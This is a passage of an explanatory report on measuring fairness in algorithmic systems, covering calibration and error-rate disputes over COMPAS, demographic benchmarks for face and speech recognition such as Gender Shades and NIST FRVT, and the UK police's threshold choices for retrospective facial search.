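Calibrated scores can still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. If Black applicants tend to live in areas with high default rates, the bank can score everyone by postcode and ignore income and credit history. As long as Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still turns away Black applicants who would have repaid. A system can also be calibrated for one characteristic and not for another. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

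### Are unequal errors themselves the harm?

Those who defend error rates as a measure of fairness start from how people are affected. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that a judge may be satisfied with a score that is equally informative about both groups, but that a defendant wrongly labeled a future criminal would see it very differently.

Chouldechova showed how to calculate that harm. If a flag always adds a fixed amount to a penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people who would not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added ten months in custody, for example, then at the COMPAS rates Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two months longer in custody, on average, than their white counterparts. They would serve that extra time even if the gap came entirely from differences in the spread of risk.

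In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Hellman (2020) argues that equal precision concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is usually about what the judge should do. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a system trades one kind of mistake against the other. In the COMPAS data, this ratio was about 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself.

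*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that a group's false positive rate does not measure any individual member's risk of being wrongly flagged. If a system accurately puts someone's chance of reoffending at 80% and flags them, the flag has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that chance would be the same if they belonged to a group with a lower false positive rate.

That argument is persuasive as long as the person's record would be the same if they belonged to the other group. It is weaker where group membership shaped the record, for instance because police stop members of that group more often. A gap in error rates is good evidence about who is harmed by mistakes, but weak evidence that a system applies a stricter standard to one group. Lawmakers have sometimes treated such a gap as proof of unfairness. For example, a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required equal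 error rates from the risk scores that courts use before trial.

### When the best possible model performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues applied this reasoning to disaggregated evaluation in general. They asked what a tester should expect from the best possible model, one that gives each person the true probability of the outcome given the available data. They limited the question to cases where accurate prediction serves every group, such as a treatment that is not in short supply and helps the highest-risk patients most.

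Even when the data represent each group accurately, the best model usually performs better for some groups than others, because factors such as poverty or pollution may have made one group sicker. Equal performance is then an unreliable sign of fairness, since a developer might achieve it by making predictions worse for one group.

The results a tester should expect depend on why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues drew causal graphs, diagrams of what influences what, for several patterns. The table shows what is guaranteed for the best model if it is not given a patient's group.

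| Pattern | Example | Calibrated in every group? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group is older, but age carries the same risk in both | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | At the same age, one group is at higher risk because of something the data leave out | No | No |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms | No | Yes |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but has different symptoms | No | No |

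If the model is given the patient's group, it is calibrated in all four cases, but equal error rates are not guaranteed in any of them. A tester who demands equal error rates without knowing which case applies may be demanding something no accurate model can achieve.

Selection bias is a further problem because the people in the test data differ systematically from those the system will serve. For example, a disease might affect 20% of people in each of two groups. A hospital's records might include everyone from the first group, but only the sick people and half of the healthy people from the second, whose members seldom come in for check-ups. A third of the second group's records would then belong to sick patients. A model that fits the records perfectly would overestimate that group's risk, and a calibration check on the same records would not reveal the error. The tester can discover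 it only by knowing how people came to be in the data. If selection had depended only on characteristics the model uses, such as age, its predictions would still hold for the wider population.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend two additions to the usual comparison of groups. The first is a conditional independence test, which checks whether group membership still helps to predict the outcome among people who are alike in some other respect. If outcomes differ by group among people with the same score, the scores are not equally calibrated. If outcomes differ by group among people with the same recorded characteristics, the model is missing something that differs between the groups.

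The second is a weighted estimate. The tester reweights the whole population to resemble one group in, say, its mix of scores, and then compares performance again. In the imaginary loan system, reweighting all the applicants to match group B's mix of scores lowers overall accuracy from 85.2% to 78%. This equals group B's accuracy, so the difference in scores explains the whole gap.

Passing this check does not justify the gap. Better data might reveal differences among the many members of group B who score 40, and the bank that scores by postcode could pass the same check. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that these methods cannot always distinguish a badly fitted model from a real difference between groups.

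They also tried the methods on US census data. Knowing people's race or ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but hardly improved predictions of who earned more than $50,000. Recorded characteristics such as a person's job also explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. A tester could reasonably conclude that the insurance model lacked relevant information about some groups, but could not tell what that information was.

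### Several verdicts on the same face recognition models

Fairness measures can disagree even when a tester looks only at false positives. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) had general-purpose AI models that accept images, and one model specialised in faces, estimate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. They set each model's threshold so that its overall false positive and false negative rates were equal, then compared false positive rates across four ethnic groups. The results for three of the models were as follows.

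| | FaceLLM-8B | Idefics3-8B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 5.1% | 11.2% | 33.7% |
| Highest group's rate minus lowest | 2.0 points | 3.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Highest rate divided by geometric mean | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.059 |

The Gini coefficient is zero when every group has the same false positive rate and rises as false positives become concentrated in fewer groups. FaceLLM-8B, the specialised model, is the fairest by the simple difference, Idefics3-8B by the ratio to the geometric mean, and Qwen2-VL-2B by the other two measures. Some of the margins are small, and three of the groups had only 670 to 800 pairs of photographs each. But the measures conflict mainly because Qwen2-VL-2B makes so many mistakes in every group that a ten-point gap is small in relative terms.

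On a second, harder set of photographs, a model that performed little better than a coin toss had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.020. The most accurate model on that set, FaceLLM-8B, had the highest, 0.293. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that a poor model can look fair because its error rates are uniformly high.

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, used a Fairness Disagreement Index to measure such conflicts. The index is zero when all the measures agree. It was between 1.10 and 1.14 for the face recognition model FaceNet and between 0.99 and 1.05 for another, ArcFace, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement. As the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates between groups shrank towards zero while the gap in false negative rates grew towards 100 percentage points, so a tester could call the same model fair or unfair depending on the measure.

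The index itself deserves little weight. Alsayed formed the groups from the first letters of people's names, so the study provides no evidence about any protected group. In the reported results, the four groups rank in the same order on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. The published formula gives about 0.9 for those results, but only about 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate, so that higher numbers are worse on every measure. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from the formula. The results are also inconsistent. Alsayed reports 90% accuracy for a group with a 5% false positive rate and a 3% false negative rate, but those rates imply an accuracy of at least 95%.

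The choice of threshold can also change whether a model appears fair. Some researchers set a separate threshold for each group to maximise accuracy within that group, then compare the results. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that this makes models look fairer than they are, and uses one threshold for everyone, as an international standard recommends. The standard calls for reporting error rates by group but, as Öztürk and colleagues note, does not prescribe a single measure of fairness.

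### Choosing a measure from the harm

A tester can start by asking what the system's output leads someone to do, and who is worse off if it is wrong.

| Harm at stake | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| People suffer a penalty they did not deserve | False positive rate, if a positive brings the penalty |
| People miss out on help they need | False negative rate, if a positive brings the help |
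| A score misleads the person relying on it | Calibration, and precision at the threshold in use |
| One group has to meet a stricter standard | Outcomes of people close to the threshold |
| One group gets fewer opportunities | Selection rate and impact ratio |

As with face recognition, the same score can harm different people depending on how it is used. Chouldechova's calculation of unequal penalties applies if a court detains defendants with high scores. If a probation service uses the scores to offer drug treatment or help with housing, a false positive gives someone extra support, and people wrongly scored as low risk miss out on that support.

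The size of each harm matters too, because it determines the right threshold. In the diabetes example, if early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, doctors should test anyone with more than a 2% chance of having the disease. Most people tested at that threshold will be healthy, so a high false positive rate is expected. Someone auditing the algorithm would do better to check whether a predicted risk of 2% matches the actual risk in each group, and how many people with diabetes the rule misses.

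Often more than one harm matters. Wrongful detention harms the defendant, and a score that means different things for different groups misleads the judge. If base rates differ, no imperfect system can fully remove both problems, so the tester should report each group's false positive rate, false negative rate, precision and base rate. A court can then see how many more people it would wrongly detain, or how many more reoffenders it would release, if it moved the threshold to narrow a gap between groups.

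## Benchmark tests that report results by group

A benchmark gives every system the same labelled cases, so others can repeat the test when a vendor releases a new version. Some of the best-known benchmarks that report results by group test face and speech software.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built their own photo collection for *Gender Shades* because those available in 2017 contained so few darker-skinned women. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of the members were women, and because most Africans have darker skin and most people in Nordic countries have lighter skin.

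Three people, including both researchers, labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point skin classification that dermatologists use to judge cancer risk. A dermatologist then decided the final labels. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The labellers judged sex from names, titles and appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

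In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru used these portraits to test three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Microsoft and IBM made two of them, and the Chinese company Megvii made the third, Face++. The table shows the share of each group that each program got wrong. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but the published figures fit together only if they are shares of each group.)

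| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%, so about 35% is very poor. The overall figures would have looked better on IJB-A, an older US government photo set in which 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. With that mix, and the same error rate in each group, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

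The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, so differences in the photos might have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and included people with a wide range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%, and Microsoft's program made no mistakes on anyone else. Photo quality is thus unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also cautioned that skin colour might not be the direct cause, because darker-skinned women may differ from the people in the training photos in face shape or in how they present their gender.

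In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies narrowed the gap without reducing overall accuracy.

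Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the first three companies suggests that naming them pushed them to act, but does not prove it. Nobody had tested the Amazon and Kairos programs on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved too.

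IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Gender Shades also described its photo set in enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune a program to those faces, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other people.

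### NIST's tests of face matching

The programs tested in Gender Shades classified the person in a single photograph as male or female. Face recognition software compares two photographs to judge whether they show the same person. A program could be good at one task and bad at the other. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people often cited studies of sex classification as evidence about face recognition, which those studies had not tested.

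Their own study for NIST did test it, on a much larger scale. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, pictures from visa and immigration applications, and pictures of travellers crossing the border.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration application photos, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, but several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had more false positives than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

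False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, and which groups had the highest rates depended on the photographs. In the mugshots, Asian people and American Indians had more false negatives than Black or white people. In the border photos, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more.

Some algorithms for searching a gallery had no detectable gap in false positives, and NIST noted that the most equitable of these were also among the most accurate. Large gaps are therefore not inevitable. The study did not investigate what caused the gaps, although the results for Chinese algorithms fit the idea that developers' training photos contribute to them.

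### How NIST forms and compares groups

NIST still runs these tests. For one-to-one matching, where the software compares two photographs, NIST currently reports results for 50 groups defined by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. For gallery searches, known as one-to-many, it uses eight groups defined by sex and four regions.

NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because it has no detailed ethnicity records for these photographs. To make the proxy more reliable, it includes only countries with little recent migration from other continents, such as Poland, Nigeria, India and Japan, which excludes the UK, France and the US. Anyone who wants to know how an algorithm treats Black British people therefore has to assume that the results for people born in West Africa are a good guide.

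When NIST measures false positives in one-to-one matching, it pairs people of the same sex, age band and region. Software rarely confuses a young Polish man with an elderly Nigerian woman, so testing such pairs reveals little. If testers instead paired people at random from 50 groups of equal size, only about one pair in 50 would come from the same group. If the software never confused people from different groups, the measured false positive rate would then be about a fiftieth of the rate for same-group pairs. Same-group pairs are also closer to real fraud, since an impostor would probably choose the passport of someone who looked similar.

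A single algorithm's false match rate can vary widely between groups. In one of NIST's examples, a threshold meant to produce about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons produced 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

The gaps between groups also differ greatly from one algorithm to another. In NIST's one-to-many tests, one algorithm had no group with a false positive rate more than three times that of Eastern European women. For another algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. NIST had set the threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery would produce a false match. At 200 times that rate, about two in five searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery would produce one.

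Part of that gap comes from the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. A larger group offers more chances for a false match. Dividing each rate by the number of women from the same region leaves a gap of about 60 times. The same correction widens the gap in another of NIST's examples, where West African women had 19 times the false positive rate of Eastern European women. The gallery contained only 10,675 West African women, which implies a gap of about 50 times per comparison. These figures are rough because they rest on the assumptions that false matches across regions are negligible and that the software compares the probe with each gallery image separately.

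### Two ways to summarise the gaps

A table of 50 error rates for every algorithm is hard to read, so NIST also publishes summary measures. NIST says that an international standard from 2024 requires two of them. One is the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean, and the other is the Gini coefficient, which economists have long used to measure income inequality. To calculate the Gini coefficient, a tester averages the differences in error rate between every pair of groups and divides that average by twice the mean error rate.

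Suppose two algorithms have the following false positives per 100,000 comparisons in four groups.

| | Algorithm P | Algorithm Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rates in the four groups | 1, 8, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 4, 8 |
| Geometric mean | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| Worst rate divided by geometric mean | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Ordinary mean | 6.25 | 5 |
| Average difference between two groups | 3.5 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient | 3.5 / 12.5 = 0.28 | 2 / 10 = 0.20 |

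The first measure rates the two algorithms equally, even though P's worst rate is eight times its best and Q's is twice its best. The Gini coefficient distinguishes them because it uses every pair of groups. But it does not show which group has the worst rate, or whether one group is far above the rest or several are moderately high. Neither measure reflects overall accuracy, so NIST also lists each algorithm's accuracy and its best and worst group rates.

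### Speech recognition

Benchmarks for speech software usually report the word error rate. The tester counts the words that the software replaced, left out or added, and divides the total by the number of words the person said. If someone says "turn left at the next light" and the software writes "turn left the next night", it has dropped one word and replaced another. The error rate is two out of six, or 33%.

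*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It matched clips from the two groups by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a large gap. Black men had the highest rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

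The averages understate how often the software was useless to Black speakers. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, the software produced unusable transcripts for 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

To find out why, Koenecke and colleagues searched the interviews for short phrases that both a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had said. In 206 such pairs, the error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain the gap, and pronunciation and rhythm were the likely causes. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used fewer features of African American Vernacular English, their error rate was close to that of white speakers elsewhere. The overall error rate for Black speakers therefore combines people whose speech the software transcribed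 fairly well with people whose speech it transcribed very badly.

The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern US, so regional accents might have contributed. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using only people from the Pacific Northwest. Averaged over four commercial systems, the error rate was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, but IBM's system had the same rate, 21%, for both. With only four speakers per group, one unusual voice could have shifted these results considerably. The results also date from 2022, three years before publication.

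*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent retest, which ran nine freely downloadable models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences aloud. All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. The table compares two of those models with the best commercial system from 2020.

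| | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2020 study, interviews) | 27% | 15% | 12 points | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2026 study, read sentences) | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Whisper-large-v3 (2026 study, read sentences) | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate of the nine models and had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but it also had the largest relative gap between Black and white speakers. Whisper-large-v3's gap was small enough to be due to chance, but both groups would get better transcripts from Qwen. Whisper was also close to equal only between Black and white speakers, since its error rate for Black speakers was about three times that of the ethnic group it served best. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and a relative measure.

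The table does not show that the gap in percentage points has halved since 2020, because the speakers were different and people speak more clearly when they read a sentence aloud than when they chat in an interview. Measuring progress would require running today's systems on the 2020 recordings.

Ginjala and colleagues also found that, on a separate collection of recordings, Whisper's overall error rate fell from 16.6% in the small version to 11.0% in large-v3, while the rate for speakers with Indian accents rose from 17.6% to 19.0%. The larger model often added words that these speakers had not said, and these additions made up half of its errors. For example, it transcribed a remark about growing sea monkeys as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

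### The choices behind a benchmark

Barocas and colleagues describe the decisions a tester makes before running any software, such as whether to look for the cause of a gap or only establish that it exists. Koenecke and colleagues needed the full interviews to measure the gap and the matched phrases to trace it to pronunciation.

Testers also have to decide whether to group people by a social category, such as race, or by a visible trait, such as skin colour. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because racial categories vary between countries and people in the same category can look very different. However, an error rate for darker-skinned women is not necessarily the error rate for Black women, since people of many ethnic backgrounds have skin of type IV or darker. Asking people how they identify would avoid guesswork, but testers who collect pictures from websites usually cannot contact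 the people in them.

Where the cases come from affects what the test can control.

| Test | Source of the cases | What the tester gained | What the tester gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buolamwini and Gebru | Portraits from parliamentary websites | A chosen balance of sex and skin type, with similar poses | Control over age, hairstyle and glasses |
| Grother and colleagues | Government records | Millions of photographs from real procedures | Ethnicity labels for most of the photographs |
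| Koenecke and colleagues | Existing research interviews | Natural speech | Speakers from the same regions |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Recordings of set sentences | The same words from every group | Natural conversation |

According to Barocas and colleagues, outside testers may be more credible than developers, but they can usually see only a system's outputs. Developers know how the parts fit together and can test a system before its release, though they seldom publish the results. Outside checks are useful even when a developer does publish, as IBM's figure of 3.5% for darker-skinned women shows.

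### What carries over to actual use

Benchmarks are good for ranking systems and tracking them over time because they test every system on the same cases. A buyer can use NIST's results to avoid an algorithm with a 200-fold gap, and the repeat of Gender Shades could measure improvement because it used the same portraits. The sizes of the gaps are less likely to hold in other settings. NIST warns that its false positive rates for one-to-many searches do not apply to other galleries, and the algorithms it tests are prototypes that may differ from the products on sale.

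Speech systems can also do well on standard benchmarks and badly on material that the benchmarks leave out. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, asked people from varied language backgrounds in the US to say American street names. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft got an average of 44% of the names wrong. Word error rate, the usual measure, gives every word equal weight, but a mistake in a street name can send a taxi or an ambulance to the wrong place.

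Speech recognition systems also make many errors on casual conversation. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports word error rates of 28.5% to 56.4% for five systems on conversational African American English. Two of them, built with a toolkit called Kaldi, had error rates of 55% and 56%, compared with 16% to 23% on their own benchmark. The experiment had no white comparison group and used fairly small models, so it does not measure a racial gap in the best current systems. But it does show that a low error rate on a benchmark may be a poor guide to the error rate for people who speak differently from those in the benchmark.

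Grother and colleagues advise anyone who operates face recognition to test their own algorithm on their own images. Even that may miss the most important step in a police investigation, which is an officer's review of the candidates the software returns. Investigators often use no threshold and have the software return a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. A search for someone who is not in the gallery then always produces false candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group. Whether an innocent person comes under suspicion depends on the officer's review, which NIST's tests do not include.

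## UK police face searches: settings, images and officers

Every UK police force can search about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, in a shared intelligence system called the Police National Database. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can submit it as a probe image, and Cognitec software looks for similar faces among the custody photographs, known as the gallery. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it takes place after the event. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software.

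A trained operator examines the photographs the software returns. If one seems to show the right person, the operator passes it to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, which describes the method in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The 401 volunteers came from the Police Cadets and from agencies that supply actors and extras. They stated their own ethnicity: 98 were Asian, 111 Black, 168 White, and 24 mixed or other. Each posed for custody-style photographs and for more casual ones indoors and outdoors, and nearly all took selfies.

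The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style photograph in the gallery, to see how often the software found it, and 3,914 without it, to see how often the software returned somebody else.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two. It could not process the remaining image. But without a threshold, every search for a person who is not in the gallery also returns someone, so the laboratory repeated the analysis at a range of thresholds.

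| Threshold | False positives | True matches found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one photograph above the threshold.

### Results by group

| | True matches found at 0.9 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.7 |
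|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 97.9% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black people | 86.9% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White people | 91.3% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, but it missed 13% of the true matches for Black people, 9% for White people and 2% for Asian people. At 0.8, it found about 99% of the true matches in all three groups, but the false positives differed between groups, so testing at only one of these thresholds would have missed one of the two problems.

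The combined false positive rate for Black people at 0.8 averages very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). At 0.9, Black men had the lowest rate of true matches, at 83%. A general upward shift in scores could explain the results for Asian people, who had more true matches than White people at 0.9 and more false positives at 0.8. It cannot explain the results for Black men, who had fewer true matches than White men at 0.9 and more false positives at 0.8.

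Black women had nearly 100 times as many false positives as White women at a threshold of 0.8, and about five times as many at 0.7. But the difference grew from about 10 percentage points at 0.8 to about 57 at 0.7, so the lower threshold does more harm despite the smaller ratio. The exact ratio at 0.8 is unreliable because 0.04% of the searches for White people amounts to about one false positive, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

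The false positive rate also varied by age. At 0.8 it was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over, and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the three younger age groups.

### The setting that police used

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to say which threshold police were using. The Home Office did disclose that the software finds over 99% of true matches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large.

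The Home Office summary says that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". If police were using a setting of 0.8 or lower, those circumstances included ordinary searches.

Police had briefly used a stricter setting. According to internal documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The council ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from about 14,000 such searches to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed the change the following month.

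The forces' concern was reasonable because a missed match can leave a dangerous offender unidentified. But the number of leads does not show how many were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the true matches. The much larger fall in leads from real searches could mean that most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person. It could also mean that CCTV pictures score lower than the test photographs even when they show the right person, so a strict threshold discards many true matches. To find out, the council could have had officers follow up a sample of leads at each setting and count how many were correct.

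Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time.

The Home Office had seen earlier signs of the problem. It updated the search software in 2021, and its tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only about a week before the laboratory's report came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

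The strict threshold does not appear to be back in use. In the year to March 2026, UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. These police inspectorate figures are reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

### Whose photographs come up

In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone in the gallery who resembles the person in the CCTV picture and may become a suspect, while the person in the picture remains unidentified. Who is at risk therefore depends on whom police search for as well as on the software, because the software mostly returns people of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture.

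The laboratory estimated this effect by reweighting its results to match the people police in England and Wales arrested between 2020 and 2022. The table applies its percentages to 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.7 for people who are not in the gallery.

| | Searches | False top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 692 | 38 |
| White women | 133 | 18 |
| Black men | 86 | 21 |
| Asian men | 72 | 35 |
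| Black women | 10 | 12 |
| Asian women | 7 | 5 |

About 130 of the 1,000 searches would return somebody. Black women would be the subject of 1% of the searches and make up 9% (about 12) of the false top candidates, while White men would be the subject of 69% and make up 29%. Only about 7 of the 10 searches for Black women would return anyone, so about 5 of the 12 Black women would have to come up in searches for other people.

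If police instead searched for equal numbers from all six groups, about 340 of the 1,000 searches would return a false candidate, and 37% of the top candidates would be Black women. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the probe images can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. This is true of each group's share of the false candidates. For example, changing the mix raises White men's share from 4% to 29%. Algorithmic bias still matters, because even with the arrest-based mix, Black women come up about nine times as often as expected from their share of the searches.

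Police decisions also affect whose faces are searched. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot, using a different algorithm, NeoFace. Ethnic minority people were 24% of the people officers chose for these checks in 2025, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of the people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The numbers are small, at 257 adults and 14 children. A false match in these checks harms the person standing in front of the officer. Ethnic minority people would face the checks more often even if the algorithm had the same error rate for everyone.

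### From the test gallery to the real one

The laboratory's gallery had equal numbers from six groups, which is useful for comparing the algorithm's performance across them, but a real police database doesn't have this balance. If the 19 million custody photographs have the same mix as the arrests, about 13 million show White men, over 400 times as many as in the test, and about 190,000 show Black women, about six times as many. A search for a White man would then have far more chances to find a lookalike than in the laboratory. The relative gap between White men and Black women might be smaller in real searches, although both groups would have more false positives at the same threshold.

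The choice of threshold also depends on the size of the gallery, and the real gallery is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's. In the laboratory's figures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, with 97.4% of true matches found and false positives in only 0.2% of searches. As long as false positives are rare, they increase roughly in proportion to the number of photographs, so 0.2% could become about 20% with the real gallery. This estimate is rough because it ignores the different mix of people and assumes that the software compares the probe with each photograph separately.

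The test photographs were also better than much of what police collect. The faces were in focus, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart, and the photographers retook blurred pictures. Lighting and backgrounds varied, and volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses, but the test included no distant figures from dark CCTV recordings. The laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality, so a threshold that suits these photographs may not suit others.

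Police Scotland used 3,813 images from CCTV, crime scenes and similar sources to search the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that many of the custody photographs were too poor for effective matching. The 2% is not directly comparable with the laboratory's 99.9%, because every volunteer in the laboratory's 3,513 searches was in the gallery, while many suspects on CCTV may never have had a custody photograph taken.

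### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia for a national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false match was 3,051. (Idemia's scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's.) At any threshold between these scores, the software found all 3,513 true matches and returned no false ones, so there was no gap between groups.

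Gaps appeared outside that range, but they were smaller than Cognitec's. The table compares the two at thresholds that gave similar overall false positive rates.

| False positives | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
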